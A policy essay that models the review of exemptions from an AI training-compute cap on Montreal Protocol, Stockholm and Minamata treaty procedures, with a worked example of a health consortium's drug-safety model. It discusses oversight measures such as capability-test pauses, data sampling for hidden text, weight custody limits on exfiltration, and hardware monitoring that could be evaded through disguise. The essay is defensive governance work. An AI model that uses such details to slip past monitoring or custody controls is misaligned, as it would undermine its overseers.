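Under a compute cap, the stock would be the models people have already trained. Starting with these models, as the halon committee in effect started with its stock, is worthwhile because reviewers can test an existing model on the applicant's task without deciding how much the task matters to society.

Unlike halon in a bank, a model isn't used up when someone uses it, so one model can serve a thousand hospitals at once. But a model can become outdated or be unavailable to an applicant. A model that a company keeps secret and won't let anyone adapt is like the gas in a working halon system, which counts towards the world total but is no help to an airline. Reviewers should count only models that the applicant can obtain and lawfully post-train.

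If developers expected to have to rely on existing models once the cap took force, they might also rush to train the largest ones they could before then, which would bring forward the very runs that worry the drafters. The halon committee noted that it didn't know whether applicants had tried to buy newly made halon before the deadline, but stocking up on halon would have done limited harm.

An alternative would be any way of doing the task without exceeding the cap, such as a smaller run, a narrower system, or a method that doesn't use AI. A smaller run usually gives a model that is slightly worse but still useful, so an applicant can truthfully say that the alternative is inferior. Reviewers therefore need to know how good the model has to be for the task.

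Suppose that the error on a task falls by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute (more exactly, that it is proportional to compute to the power −0.1). Take the health consortium's task of predicting the side effects of drugs, and suppose that a model trained with 10^22 FLOP misses 40 percent of the serious ones. Then:

| Training compute | Serious side effects missed |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 40 percent |
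| 10^23 FLOP | 32 percent |
| 10^24 FLOP (the cap) | 25 percent |
| 3×10^24 FLOP (the request) | 23 percent |

These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. If doctors can use a model that misses 30 percent, the consortium doesn't need an exemption. If they need one that misses no more than 20 percent, the exemption won't help, because reaching that level would take about ten times the cap. The extra compute makes a difference only if the highest miss rate doctors can accept is between 23 and 25 percent. An applicant can lawfully produce most of such a table by training smaller models and extrapolating, and should have to do so before requesting an exemption.

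The duty to minimise use carries over easily to AI, where the applicant should request the smallest run that would meet the requirement. The duty to research alternatives is harder to apply. A better substitute for methyl bromide reduced demand for the pesticide without creating other risks. The corresponding AI research would look for ways to get the same performance from less compute, and general methods of that kind would let everyone build more capable models under the cap. It would be safer to require research that helps only with the applicant's task, such as collecting better data on drug reactions.

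Market disruption should not be grounds for an exemption, because a cap low enough to matter is supposed to stop some profitable training runs. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could show that a cap disrupted its market, and its own government would judge the claim.

### When the reason is greater capability

Suppose a developer applies to train a model with a hundred times the permitted compute because a more capable model would speed up medical research. The purpose concerns health, and the claim might well be true, but it is impossible to assess under a test like Decision IV/25 because the applicant hasn't named a use.

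TEAP's handbook for essential uses calls for a detailed description of the use, an explanation of why the quantity is necessary, and an account of the alternatives the applicant investigated. TEAP doesn't evaluate nominations that identify a use without requesting a specific quantity. The developer here does the opposite, requesting a quantity of FLOP but naming no particular task to justify it. Without a definite task, nobody can say whether an existing model would be good enough. "Necessary" then means only that more capability is better than less, which any applicant could claim for a run of any size.

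Reviewers could reject requests that don't specify a benefit as incomplete. This would be hard on researchers who don't know in advance what a larger model would be good for, and some useful discoveries would come late or not at all. But the cap would not limit anyone if developers could get exemptions for unspecified benefits.

Naming a task doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. A government might say that it needs a larger model to find flaws in hospital software before criminals do. The task is definite and concerns safety, and the government could test existing models on it and show that they miss too many flaws. The request might pass every part of the Montreal test, but the resulting model would be unusually good at finding flaws that criminals could exploit.

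### Adding a safety test

In both Montreal Protocol decisions, the words about health and the environment apply to the substitutes, not to the exempted chemical. The Parties could manage without a separate safety test for the chemical because they set the amount. A tonne of a given halon does roughly the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it, so approving a tonnage also limited the harm. Approving a number of FLOP doesn't reliably limit the harm, because nobody knows how many it takes to train a dangerous model, and in the software case greater need even comes with greater danger.

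A safety test would rule out exemptions for general-purpose models above the existing frontier, which seems the right result. *Taking control* acknowledges that experts don't know how to prove a very powerful system safe, and if they did, there would be less reason for a cap. But the developer of a narrow model may be able to argue that it is safe because of what it never learns, for instance if its training data contain no ordinary text or computer code. Reviewers can check this argument, although it is weaker than proof.

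Reviewers should ask whether a run is needed even if it seems safe, because they will sometimes be wrong about safety. A test of need limits how often this happens by keeping the number of approvals down. Suppose that one approved run in 200 is dangerous. The chance of approving at least one dangerous run is then about 5 percent with ten approvals and about 39 percent with a hundred.

Putting these pieces together gives a test along the following lines:

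1. The applicant names a task, shows that health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it, and states how well the model must perform.
2. No existing model that the applicant can obtain performs that well, even after lawful post-training.
3. No run under the cap, narrower system or method without AI would do so either, and the requested run is the smallest that would.
4. The applicant gives positive evidence that the model won't gain dangerous abilities. Strong need cannot make up for weak evidence here.

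Independent reviewers should examine all four parts of the test, including the importance of the task. The third part comes largely from the Montreal tests but depends much more on a stated level of performance. The fourth has no equivalent there.

### Applying the test to the consortium

Predicting the side effects of drugs is a health purpose, but whether the model is necessary for it depends on what good predictions would change. If drug regulators would act on them, by ordering a further trial or a warning, the consortium can ask those regulators how many missed side effects they would tolerate. If regulators wouldn't act on them, the consortium has the reverse of the fingerprint problem, because its method works in the laboratory but the relevant institution doesn't accept it. It would then be hard to call the run necessary yet.

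The consortium could next test whether an existing model is good enough. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both took more compute to train than the consortium is requesting, and anyone can download them. The consortium could post-train one with up to 10^23 FLOP and test it on drugs whose side effects became known only after the model's training data ended, since it might remember the answers for older drugs. At MIRI's price, the post-training would cost about $100,000, a small fraction of the cost of the full run. If the model did well, the exemption would be unnecessary, just as the bank of existing halons made new production unnecessary.

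A poor result would leave the question of a smaller run, and here the decisive fact is the consortium's data. The compute requested would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose that the consortium has only 500 billion tokens of chemical, trial and patient records. Training the same model once on all of them would take

6 × (5×10^10) × (5×10^11) = 1.5×10^23 FLOP

which is under the cap. The consortium could use up the rest of its request by making the model much larger or by repeating the data many times, and would have to show that this helped. Or it could add 9.5 trillion tokens of general text. The result would be a general-purpose language model with some medical training, and the request would fail the safety part of the test however many patients it might help.

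If the consortium really had 10 trillion tokens of specialised data, perhaps from molecular simulations, it would have a serious case. The reviewers would still need to consider that a model able to predict which molecules harm people could help someone look for poisons. They could test for this ability in the smaller models the consortium had trained to support its application, although a larger model might be better at it.

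On the facts so far, the answer should be no. The consortium hasn't shown how accurate the model must be, what an adapted existing model can do, or what data it would train on. It can establish all three without exceeding the cap.

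## How a request is reviewed

Under the Montreal Protocol, a grower who wants methyl bromide applies to a national government. If the government supports the request, it sends a nomination to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC), the part of TEAP that handles critical uses, assesses the nomination first. If the Parties approve it, the government can authorise the grower to buy the chemical, but the grower still has to find a supplier.

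### The yearly cycle

The Parties set the dates in 2004 in Annex I to Decision XVI/4, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes as *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*.

| Due by | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 January | Governments submit nominations |
| 7 February | The secretariat forwards them to MBTOC's co-chairs, for small subgroups to read |
| 28 February | Subgroups give first findings and list their questions |
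| 7 March | The co-chairs send findings and questions to the government |
| 28 March | The government answers |
| 11 April | MBTOC meets and proposes recommendations |
| Early May | TEAP reviews them and finalises its interim report |
| Mid-May | The secretariat publishes the report |
| Early July | The government can meet MBTOC at the Parties' mid-year working group |
| Early August | The government supplies missing information or appeals |
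| Late August | MBTOC reassesses incomplete and disputed nominations |
| Early October | The Parties receive the final report |

The Parties usually vote in the last quarter of the year, so a nomination takes nine or ten months. Under the methyl bromide calendar, a government can respond twice, in March, before the committee has recommended anything, and again in August. Essential uses had a simpler timetable under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/18*. Governments nominated by 1 January and TEAP reported by 31 March, with no dated stage for questions or appeals.

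MBTOC can recommend the full amount, recommend less, recommend against the nomination, or declare itself unable to assess it, in which case it must explain what information is missing. The Parties settled on these categories after the committee simply "noted" some nominations in 2003, which left the Parties struggling to decide how much methyl bromide to allow. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/54*, the Parties told the committee to hold a special meeting and sort the noted nominations into recommended, not recommended and unable to assess. The Parties then held an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to deal with the methyl bromide business left over from 2003, according to UNEP.

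The nominating government bears the burden of proof, but MBTOC must justify its recommendations too. To propose a cut or a refusal, it must cite evidence and show where alternatives work in similar circumstances. It must also explain any difference in how it treats two countries' nominations for the same use. These duties shift some of the burden to the reviewers. If they doubt a grower's claim but can't point to a comparable farm, they have weak grounds for a cut.

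MBTOC uses standard presumptions so that it doesn't have to argue about every farm's dose from scratch. Fumigators usually mix methyl bromide with another soil fumigant, chloropicrin, and cover the ground with plastic. The committee presumes that they use a barrier film that holds the gas in, and that they apply no more than a set dose. The maximum for controlling soil diseases under such a film is 12.5 grams of methyl bromide per square metre for strawberries and vegetables and 15 grams for plant nurseries. The committee reduces larger requests to fit, unless the law requires a higher dose or the government shows that its circumstances differ. It can't change the presumptions without the Parties' approval.

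### Fourteen hectares on Prince Edward Island

By 2024 only one nomination was left. Canada asked for 2.850 tonnes for 2025, to fumigate a nursery on Prince Edward Island that grows strawberry runners, the young plants from which farmers start their crops. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) gives the dose as 20 grams per square metre, or 200 kilograms per hectare. The request would therefore treat

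2,850 ÷ 200 ≈ 14 hectares

MBTOC did not cut the request because it accepts 20 grams for certified nursery plants, although it noted that most studies had found lower doses effective. Under the ordinary nursery limit of 15 grams, it would have cut the request to about 2.1 tonnes.

The harder question was whether the nursery needed methyl bromide at all. Growers elsewhere in Canada use chloropicrin alone, but the island's provincial government forbids this for fear of contaminating groundwater. It does allow the mixture of chloropicrin and methyl bromide, and well tests since 2015 had detected neither chemical. MBTOC thought chloropicrin alone could replace methyl bromide if the province authorised it, but it could not require the province to do so.

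The other candidate was growing the plants indoors without soil. In reply to MBTOC's questions, Canada called this a suitable alternative and said that its higher cost was no reason for further delay. Read strictly, that answer should have led the committee to reject the request. The committee nevertheless recommended the full amount, describing it as the final step in Canada's phase-out. The best explanation is probably that it was giving users time to switch, as it sometimes had in earlier rounds, since Canada had cited difficulties in expanding indoor production.

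MBTOC reached its interim recommendation in Ho Chi Minh City on 11–14 March, a month earlier than the calendar required. According to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *TEAP Progress Report* (2024), its co-chairs presented the request to the working group in Montreal in July. The final report followed in August. The Parties met in Bangkok from 28 October to 1 November, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions* (2024). In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, they permitted 2.85 tonnes, minus any available stocks, and noted Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026.

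Without the decision, Canadian law would have banned manufacturing or importing methyl bromide for such a use (Health Canada, 2024). The grower also needed a permit from the provincial government. The Ozone Secretariat (2024) said that this nomination appeared to be the last for a critical use. In June 2025, Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* that Canada's pesticide regulator had cancelled the use of methyl bromide to fumigate soil before planting.

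The request covered only 14 hectares, yet it went through an 18-member committee and a nine-month procedure. The Parties had decided in 2004 that the same criteria should apply to nominations of every size, though they invited MBTOC to propose a quicker method for small ones. In the first round, the committee had more than 140 nominations to review, for about 18,700 tonnes.

### What national screening adds and hides

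An American grower had to start much earlier. EPA's 2015 notice required growers who wanted methyl bromide in January 2018 to apply by 15 September 2015. The agency needed about four months to prepare a nomination with other departments. The international review took most of 2016, and the schedule allowed another year for the domestic regulation that would allocate the approved amount. A grower therefore had to predict more than two years ahead which pests would be a problem and which alternatives would work.

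When a national agency screens requests first, it brings local knowledge into the review before the international experts begin. In a 2013 notice, EPA told flour millers that published data showed no statistically significant difference in pest control between methyl bromide and two alternatives, another gas and heat. It told tomato and pepper growers that no single substitute controlled every pest, but that combinations worked as well as methyl bromide or better. From this notice, applicants knew which findings they had to answer. EPA had also said in a 2007 notice that it would reject applications with any missing data but allow corrections of minor errors. The number of sectors that the United States nominated fell from seventeen for 2006 to one for 2017. EPA attributes the drop to better alternatives, and the figures don't show how much the screening contributed.

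However, MBTOC sees only the cases a government has chosen to support, so it may never learn that a rejected grower had a stronger case than a nominated one. EPA also encouraged growers in similar circumstances to apply together, and UNEP's handbook urged governments to merge similar nominations so that nobody could trace confidential information to a single producer. But merging can also hide a grower who could switch to a substitute among neighbours who can't.

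EPA let applicants mark information as confidential, except on the sheet summarizing the application, which the agency could always publish. In 2007 it also asked anyone claiming confidentiality for a second version without the confidential information, which it could put in the public file. Both the 2007 and 2013 notices warned that confidentiality claims might delay the review, which gave applicants a reason to limit them.

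### What a developer should file

The proposed compute caps contain no comparable procedure, so a review of training runs would have to be based partly on this one. Applications could go through a national government, which would check that each was complete and forward it with an opinion, even if it opposed the request. The international reviewers would then see all the demand for exemptions. Governments would lose the power to stop a weak application early, but could still argue against it.

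A complete file would need to contain:

- the task, the level of performance it requires, and evidence from whoever would use the results
- test results from existing models and from smaller lawful runs
- the number of parameters and tokens, the total FLOP, and the chips, site and dates
- the training code and a full inventory of the data
- tests for dangerous abilities in the largest model the applicant can lawfully train
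- a public summary with no confidential passages.

As with methyl bromide, reviewers could use presumptions that the applicant can rebut with evidence. They might assume that a developer trains on each piece of data once, unless smaller runs show that repetition helps, and calculate the permitted compute from the number of parameters and tokens. But reviewers can't cut compute as simply as they can cut a tonnage. A grower with a quarter less methyl bromide can still fumigate three-quarters of the field, whereas a model trained with a quarter less compute may miss its required accuracy. Reviewers who recommend less compute should therefore state the performance they expect from the smaller run.

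MBTOC's duty to cite similar cases would not suit compute requests, because reviewers will often have no similar run to cite. The lack of a similar run is also a reason for caution. Reviewers should explain a refusal in full, but they should not have to prove that someone else has managed with less compute.

### Inspecting code and data

A leaked training method could help other developers train more capable models below the cap, so reviewers need to read the code without taking copies.

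The reviewers could work at the developer's site, or in a secure room run by the treaty's agency, on computers with no network connection. An agency official would check their notes for secrets before they left, because if the developer did this, it could remove criticism along with the code. The deciding states would receive the full report, and a shorter public version would give the reasons but leave out the methods.

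The developer could change the code or data after the review. To prevent this, it would file a cryptographic hash of each, a short string of characters that is calculated from the files and changes if they do. Inspectors could recalculate the hashes just before training began, so the agency would not have to keep a copy of the code or data.

Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, but a random sample goes a long way. If one record in a thousand contains ordinary text that the inventory doesn't mention, the chance of finding at least one such record in a sample of 500 is

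1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 percent

If one record in a thousand contains hidden text, a random sample of 5,000 records has an over 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample this large is worth the trouble because one-thousandth of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion, roughly the length of 100,000 books. The reviewers must draw the sample themselves, and they must be able to recognise hidden text, because a developer could disguise it as something else, such as coded laboratory data.

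### A 120-day calendar

Reviewers could accept exemption requests on four fixed dates a year, which would let them compare requests and consider their combined risk. If they accepted requests only once a year, much of the evidence would be out of date by the time they reviewed it.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The government forwards the application |
| 10 | Reviewers accept the file as complete or return it with a list of what is missing |
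| 40 | After inspecting the code and data, reviewers send their questions |
| 60 | The developer answers |
| 75 | Reviewers publish an interim recommendation |
| 90 | The developer and any member state can submit objections and new evidence |
| 105 | Reviewers publish a final recommendation |
| 120 | The deciding states vote |

Developers would complain that a four-month review still takes longer than many training runs, and if the review delays a medical model, people could die. But the applicant can use its chips for lawful runs in the meantime and keep working with existing models. On day 105, the reviewers should also check again whether a suitable model has appeared since the application. If one has, the exemption is no longer necessary.

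An application that has not received a vote in favour by day 120 should be refused. MIRI's online draft approves a run if reviewers don't respond within 30 days, but only if the run is below the cap. Above the cap, the default should be refusal because reviewers can correct a mistaken refusal at the next round but can't undo a mistaken approval. Automatic approval would also give applicants a reason to flood the reviewers with applications. If reviewers could handle 10 applications in a quarter and received 25, 15 might be approved without proper review.

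If silence counts as refusal, a hostile government could defeat a good application by doing nothing. The reviewers should therefore have to send every application to the vote on time, even if they were unable to assess it, and each state should have to record its position. The Montreal Protocol also requires a positive decision for a critical use. When the Parties failed to finish in 2003, pressure to settle the matter led them to meet again within months, well before the 2005 phase-out date.

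### Appeals and emergencies

A government that disagrees with MBTOC can send it more information and ask for a reassessment. The same committee hears the appeal, but the Parties make the final decision. This works reasonably well for disputes about evidence. But wrongly approving a training run is more dangerous than wrongly refusing one, so opponents of a request need a similar right. Any member state should be able to send a favourable recommendation back once with written reasons, which the reviewers must answer before the vote.

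In an emergency, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a Party use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide if it notifies the secretariat. The secretariat and TEAP evaluate the use afterwards, and the next Meeting of the Parties can give guidance for future cases. A country could therefore use seven times as much as Canada requested in 2024 before any review. According to UNEP's handbook, no Party had used the rule by June 2005.

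Evaluation afterwards is acceptable when the worst outcome is 20 tonnes of a gas, but it would come too late for a dangerous model. An outbreak of disease or a wave of cyberattacks could still justify a faster review that takes perhaps 14 days and ends in a vote. A review of that length would add about a third to the consortium's 43-day run. A health agency that expected to need a model in a pandemic could also have its code and safety tests reviewed in advance, leaving only the new data to check.

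An applicant who has used the fast route for an emergency training run should have to use the ordinary calendar if the same need arises again. Under a separate American scheme for emergency pesticide use, EPA dropped the public comment period on a request to treat 8,000 acres of cranberries because the request was urgent. It did so even though it was publishing the notice under a rule for uses that applicants had already requested in at least three earlier years.

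### The consortium's application

The health consortium files its original request on 1 January, with the gaps already described, and the reviewers return it as incomplete on 11 January.

The consortium applies again on 1 April with much stronger evidence. Drug regulators have said they would act on the model's predictions if it missed no more than 23 percent of serious side effects. The best existing model misses 31 percent, even after post-training. Error rates in smaller runs follow the curve assumed earlier, and the consortium has 10 trillion tokens of molecular simulations.

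By 11 May the reviewers have sampled 5,000 records and found four that contain passages from laboratory manuals. The consortium removes all such text from the data and files a new hash. The reviewers also calculate that the consortium has asked for too much compute. According to its own curve, a miss rate of 23 percent requires about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, so in their interim recommendation on 15 June the reviewers accept the need for a run of that size and no larger.

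The reviewers can't assess the safety evidence. The consortium tested its models for the ability to identify poisons, but the largest had used only 10^23 FLOP, and the requested run would be 25 times bigger. The consortium could lawfully train and test a model just under the cap, and the requested run would then be only 2.5 times bigger than the largest model tested. Training this smaller model would take about 14 days on the consortium's 2,000 chips, but under MIRI's draft it would need approval first. The consortium can't get the approval, train the model and test it by 30 June.

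The final recommendation on 15 July is therefore still "unable to assess", and the states refuse the request on 30 July. The consortium can apply again on 1 October and expect a decision by 29 January, almost thirteen months after it first applied. The training run itself would take about 36 days. If the consortium had trained and tested the larger model before applying, it could have had a decision in four months.

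## Conditions and expiry dates attached to an approval

If the health consortium's next application succeeds, the states will still have to decide exactly what they are permitting. Under the Montreal Protocol, an essential-use exemption covers a set quantity of one chemical for a set period, and the Parties may attach conditions, according to UNEP's handbook. Conditions on an exemption from a compute cap would also have to cover the resulting model, because people can copy, retrain and release it long after the training run ends.

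### A tonnage for a named use and year

The Parties approve each use of methyl bromide separately, for one year at a time. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/4* lists twelve American uses for 2013, from 461.186 tonnes for strawberry fields to 0.476 tonnes for nursery stock. They add up to 562.326 tonnes, and the United States could produce and import up to that amount for them, "minus available stocks".

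Only the national total was binding. The Parties wrote that governments "shall endeavour" to allocate the chemical among crops as listed, so moving five tonnes from tomatoes to strawberries would not have broken the American limit.

The deduction for stocks was weaker than it looks. For 2005, the first year of the phase-out, the Parties approved more methyl bromide for use than for new production, and governments had to cover the difference from stocks. But the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3* counts only stocks "that the Party has recognized to be available". The Parties approved about 9,553 tonnes of American use for 2005. American companies had held more than that in 2004, 12,994 tonnes, according to figures collected by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The United States still produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, and company inventories fell by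 only about 3,000 tonnes.

TEAP fairly points out that stocks are private property and that their owners may not make them available for critical uses. But a deduction does little if the applicant's own government decides how much to deduct.

### Decision Ex.I/4

The Parties agreed on the general conditions for methyl bromide in 2004, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*. Any government that applied again after 2005 had to submit a national strategy for ending its critical uses. The strategy had to aim to avoid any increase in consumption "except for unforeseen circumstances", speed up the approval of substitutes, and reduce emissions. It also had to include an estimate of how quickly users would adopt the substitutes.

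Governments with exemptions also had to file yearly accounts of how much they had produced, imported, exported and used, and how much was left. For 2023, for example, Canada reported that it had imported and used all 4.65 tonnes the Parties had authorised and had nothing left in stock.

Decision Ex.I/4 contains no penalty for missing these aims. It puts pressure only on governments that expect to apply again, because TEAP compares the new request with the strategy and the Parties take the strategy into account.

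The rule against increases didn't prevent every increase. The amount approved for Israel rose from 880 tonnes for 2006 to 967 for 2007, and Australia's rose from 28.7 tonnes for 2011 to 31.7 for 2012. Unforeseen circumstances may explain both. The rule also didn't require reductions, and Canada received 5.261 tonnes every year from 2015 to 2020. A plan of yearly reductions later brought its request down to 2.85 tonnes for 2025.

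A larger gap in the accounts is that only governments applying for exemptions have to report their stocks, so they can stop reporting once they stop applying. TEAP says it is unclear what happened to the stocks that former applicants once reported, and it thinks other holdings that nobody has to report may come to about 1,000 tonnes. A duty to report should last as long as whatever is being reported exists, which could be indefinitely for a trained model.

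A government can also ask the Parties to reconsider an approved amount in exceptional circumstances. Decision Ex.I/3 gives three examples: a substitute loses its registration, pests become resistant to it, or the savings TEAP assumed prove impossible.

### Closing the inhaler exemption

CFC inhalers were harder to phase out because patients depended on them. In 1997, TEAP thought industrialised countries might make most of the switch by 2000 and need very little CFC for inhalers by 2005. Ten years later, the Parties were still approving CFCs for 2008 and 2009 (Ozone Secretariat, *Review of essential-use decisions*, 2008).

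In 2003 the Parties stopped relying on forecasts and adopted Decision XV/5, which required each industrialised country to submit a plan by mid-2005 for ending its domestic use of CFC inhalers whose only active ingredient was salbutamol, a common drug for relieving asthma attacks. The plan had to include a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for these inhalers, the measures it would take to meet that date and, where needed, steps to keep developing countries supplied. A country without a plan would get no CFCs for any essential use after the Parties' meeting at the end of 2005, apart from the small emergency allowance.

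Each government had to choose a cut-off date before it could get another approval. This requirement is much stronger than Decision Ex.I/4, but letting each government choose its own date made it easier to accept. For inhalers with other active ingredients, the Parties asked for dates "as soon as practicable".

They tightened the terms again in 2007. Manufacturers had to give a timetable for reformulating each product and could hold no more than a year's supply of CFCs. A named group of countries could make no further nominations for 2010 or later.

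By 2014 only China (235.05 tonnes) and Russia (212 tonnes) still had exemptions for CFC inhalers, and Russia did not intend to apply again. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2*, the Parties asked governments to consider banning the launch or sale of new CFC inhaler products, even ones already approved, but did not require a ban. A new inhaler brings new patients who depend on it, and their needs become the argument for the next exemption. The Parties repeated the request for 2015 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/2*, when only China still had an exemption, of 182.61 tonnes.

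A cut-off can also come with a promise of enough supply to last until that date. The Ozone Secretariat records that the Parties agreed to consider a last request for methyl bromide for Californian strawberries, with enough for growers to complete their transition by the end of 2016.

### Exemptions that expire by default

The Stockholm Convention, adopted in 2001, covers persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down very slowly. When its member states ban a chemical, they usually agree on a list of "specific exemptions" for particular uses. A state can claim one by sending a written notice to the secretariat. According to the Convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes*, the secretariat checks that an authorised official sent the notice, that it is complete and that the exemption is available. No expert panel examines whether that particular state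 needs the exemption.

Because exemptions get so little review at the start, the expiry date is the main limit on them. The Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* explains that a registration normally lapses five years after the ban on the chemical takes effect. The conference of member states can extend it by up to five years. A state that wants an extension must apply at least 12 months before the last conference held before its exemption expires, and must justify its continuing need. Once no state is registered for a particular exemption, no state can register for it again.

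South Korea is the only state that has asked to extend an exemption under the Stockholm Convention, according to the convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. It wanted to keep using two groups of chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, in firefighting foam. In 2025 the conference granted both requests, with extensions of four years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) notes that many delegates had reservations and that some suggested limiting the scope or length of the extension.

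One applicant is too few to show how strict the conference would be with many. The lapsed exemptions are better evidence. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* shows that Brazil, Czechia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye let their exemptions for a flame retardant used in building insulation lapse in November 2019. The European Union, which had estimated its production and use at 13,000 tonnes a year, had ended its exemption in 2017. However, these exemptions had no agreed tonnage. China's entry for producing the same flame retardant lists the quantity as "Not known".

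Five years is only the default length of an exemption. At the 2025 conference, governments banned a group of chlorinated paraffins, whose uses include making plastics flexible, but allowed some uses in replacement parts and in space and defence equipment until as late as 2041.

The Stockholm Convention has a second category, "acceptable purposes", for a few uses of PFOS and the insecticide DDT. These have no expiry date, but the conference periodically reviews whether they are still needed. *Evaluation of the continued need for PFOS, its salts and PFOSF* describes three reviews of PFOS. In 2015 the conference concluded that states might still need it. In 2019 it kept one acceptable purpose, a bait for leaf-cutting ants, and gave firefighting foam and one kind of metal plating time-limited exemptions instead. The 2023 review mainly encouraged states to seek and use alternatives. In 2025 the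 conference decided that a few places still needed DDT against malaria, and it will review that need again at its next meeting.

The difference between a specific exemption and an acceptable purpose matters most when governments can't agree. The exemption then ends because they haven't extended it, while the acceptable purpose continues until they agree to abolish it.

Under Article 6 of the Minamata Convention on mercury, exemptions expire no later than five years after the phase-out date for the product or process. The Conference of the Parties can extend an exemption only once, by up to five years, and no exemption can last more than ten years past the phase-out date. For products with a 2020 phase-out date, the last possible year is therefore 2030.

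| Exemption | When it ends | How a state can keep it | Agreed quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, critical use | Usually after one year | New nomination and review | Yes |
| Stockholm, specific exemption | Normally after five years | Extension of up to five years | Usually none |
| Stockholm, acceptable purpose | No date | Continues unless the conference ends it | None |
| Minamata | At most five years after the phase-out date | One extension of up to five years | None |

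### The UV-328 exemption

Expiry dates don't help much if governments can add new exemptions later. In 2023 the Stockholm conference banned UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from ultraviolet light. Two years later Ethiopia asked for a further exemption, for tapes, adhesives and coatings in aircraft. Many countries were waiting for aircraft that contained the additive and feared that accepting delivery would breach the treaty.

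IPEN (2025), a network of environmental groups, objected that no one had ever reopened a listing to add an exemption and warned of "a dangerous precedent". The European Union was willing to support an exemption if it was as short as possible and no longer than five years, according to EU Monitor.

The conference added the exemption. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) allows use but not new production, and ends the exemption by the end of 2030. Amendments take effect a year after the UN notifies governments, so the exemption could not start before October 2026, which left it a little over four years.

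In a linked decision, the conference strongly urged governments not to add exemptions this way again, and asked those using the Convention's specific exemptions to report annually on quantities and progress towards stopping. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates worried about rewarding companies that stay silent until after a ban and then ask for an exemption. The decision's wording does not prevent governments from adding another exemption this way. An AI agreement should say that its exemption procedure is the only way to exceed the cap for a single run. Otherwise, disappointed applicants will ask governments to amend the treaty.

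### A FLOP budget for one run

An approval under a compute cap should name the model, the data, the site, the chips and the maximum number of FLOP. It should require the developer to keep to these terms, not just to "endeavour" to do so. Otherwise the developer could move part of its compute budget from a drug model to a language model that the safety review didn't cover.

The compute budget has to include failed work. Large runs stop when hardware breaks, and developers return to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and repeat some steps. If failed work didn't count, a developer could declare half a run a failure and still use what it learned. A small separate allowance for repeated steps and testing would be fairer than a budget that assumes no failures.

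The consortium's chips would perform 6.9×10^22 operations a day, so any overrun would grow each day by almost 3 percent of its 2.5×10^24 FLOP budget. The developer should have to stop at the limit and report any overrun within 24 hours.

A developer that exceeds its approved compute budget should lose whatever the overrun produced. MIRI's draft lets a state seek permission to resume, but the rules should instead require the developer to return to the last checkpoint within the budget and hand over everything trained after it. The developer would then have paid for the extra training without gaining anything from it.

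### Pauses and capability tests

A model's abilities can change during training, so the approval should require the developer to stop at set points and let the agency's testers examine a checkpoint. Training would resume only with the testers' written consent. Methyl bromide exemptions don't need such pauses because a fumigation doesn't reveal new dangers partway through.

Each test should follow only a small increase in training compute over the last model tested. The consortium's application already requires tests on a model just under the 10^24 FLOP cap, so pausing to test at 1.5×10^24 and 2×10^24 FLOP would keep each increase to about 50% or less. At the planned speed, these pauses would come after about 22 and 29 days of training.

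A checkpoint from the middle of a run can seem less capable than it is. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model's weights towards the end of training, and this often improves performance noticeably. Testers should therefore make a copy, train it briefly with these smaller adjustments, and test that. They should also briefly train a second copy on the dangerous task, because someone who stole the model would do the same. Both copies would stay in the secure room, and the agency would delete them afterwards.

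The agency has to set the stopping point before the run starts, when nobody has yet spent the money. A model that predicts side effects will inevitably have some ability to predict toxicity, so the agency can't require that it have none. The test could measure how often the model picks the more poisonous of two unfamiliar molecules. Suppose that freely available tools get 70 percent right and the agency would stop the run at 75 percent. The margin of error would be about 9 percentage points with 100 pairs of molecules, which is too wide to distinguish those scores, and about 3 points with 1,000 pairs.

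Even a good test covers only the dangers people thought of, so the limits on the data and on access to the model have to guard against the rest.

### Custody, further training and release

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run it. The consortium's 50 billion weights would take up 100 gigabytes at two bytes each, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

The consortium could keep the weights encrypted at one site, with the agency holding part of the key. Outside users would send questions and receive predictions without handling the weights. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow theft over the network. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy the 100-gigabyte model, while the consortium could still send out a million predictions a day of a thousand bytes each.

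The approval should set a separate limit on further training. MIRI's draft allows 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which suits models that never needed an exemption. If it also applied to exempt models, the consortium could pass the safety tests with a drug model and then train it to design poisons. The approval should allow only small updates, followed by new tests. It should also forbid training other models on the exempt model's answers, because this can transfer some of its abilities without copying its weights.

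Public release of a model should require a separate decision by the states, because they can withdraw permission to use a model kept at one guarded site but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

These permissions should also expire at different times. Permission to train should lapse within months, since a suitable smaller model might appear. Permission to use the finished model could last longer, but it also needs an end date because people may discover new ways to misuse an old model, and renewal would require testing it again.

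### What inspectors can verify

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to working. Some are ready now. Cloud companies already record the chips and hours their customers use, and meters can detect the steady, heavy power draw of a large training run. Software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when developers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against those who try to disguise their work.

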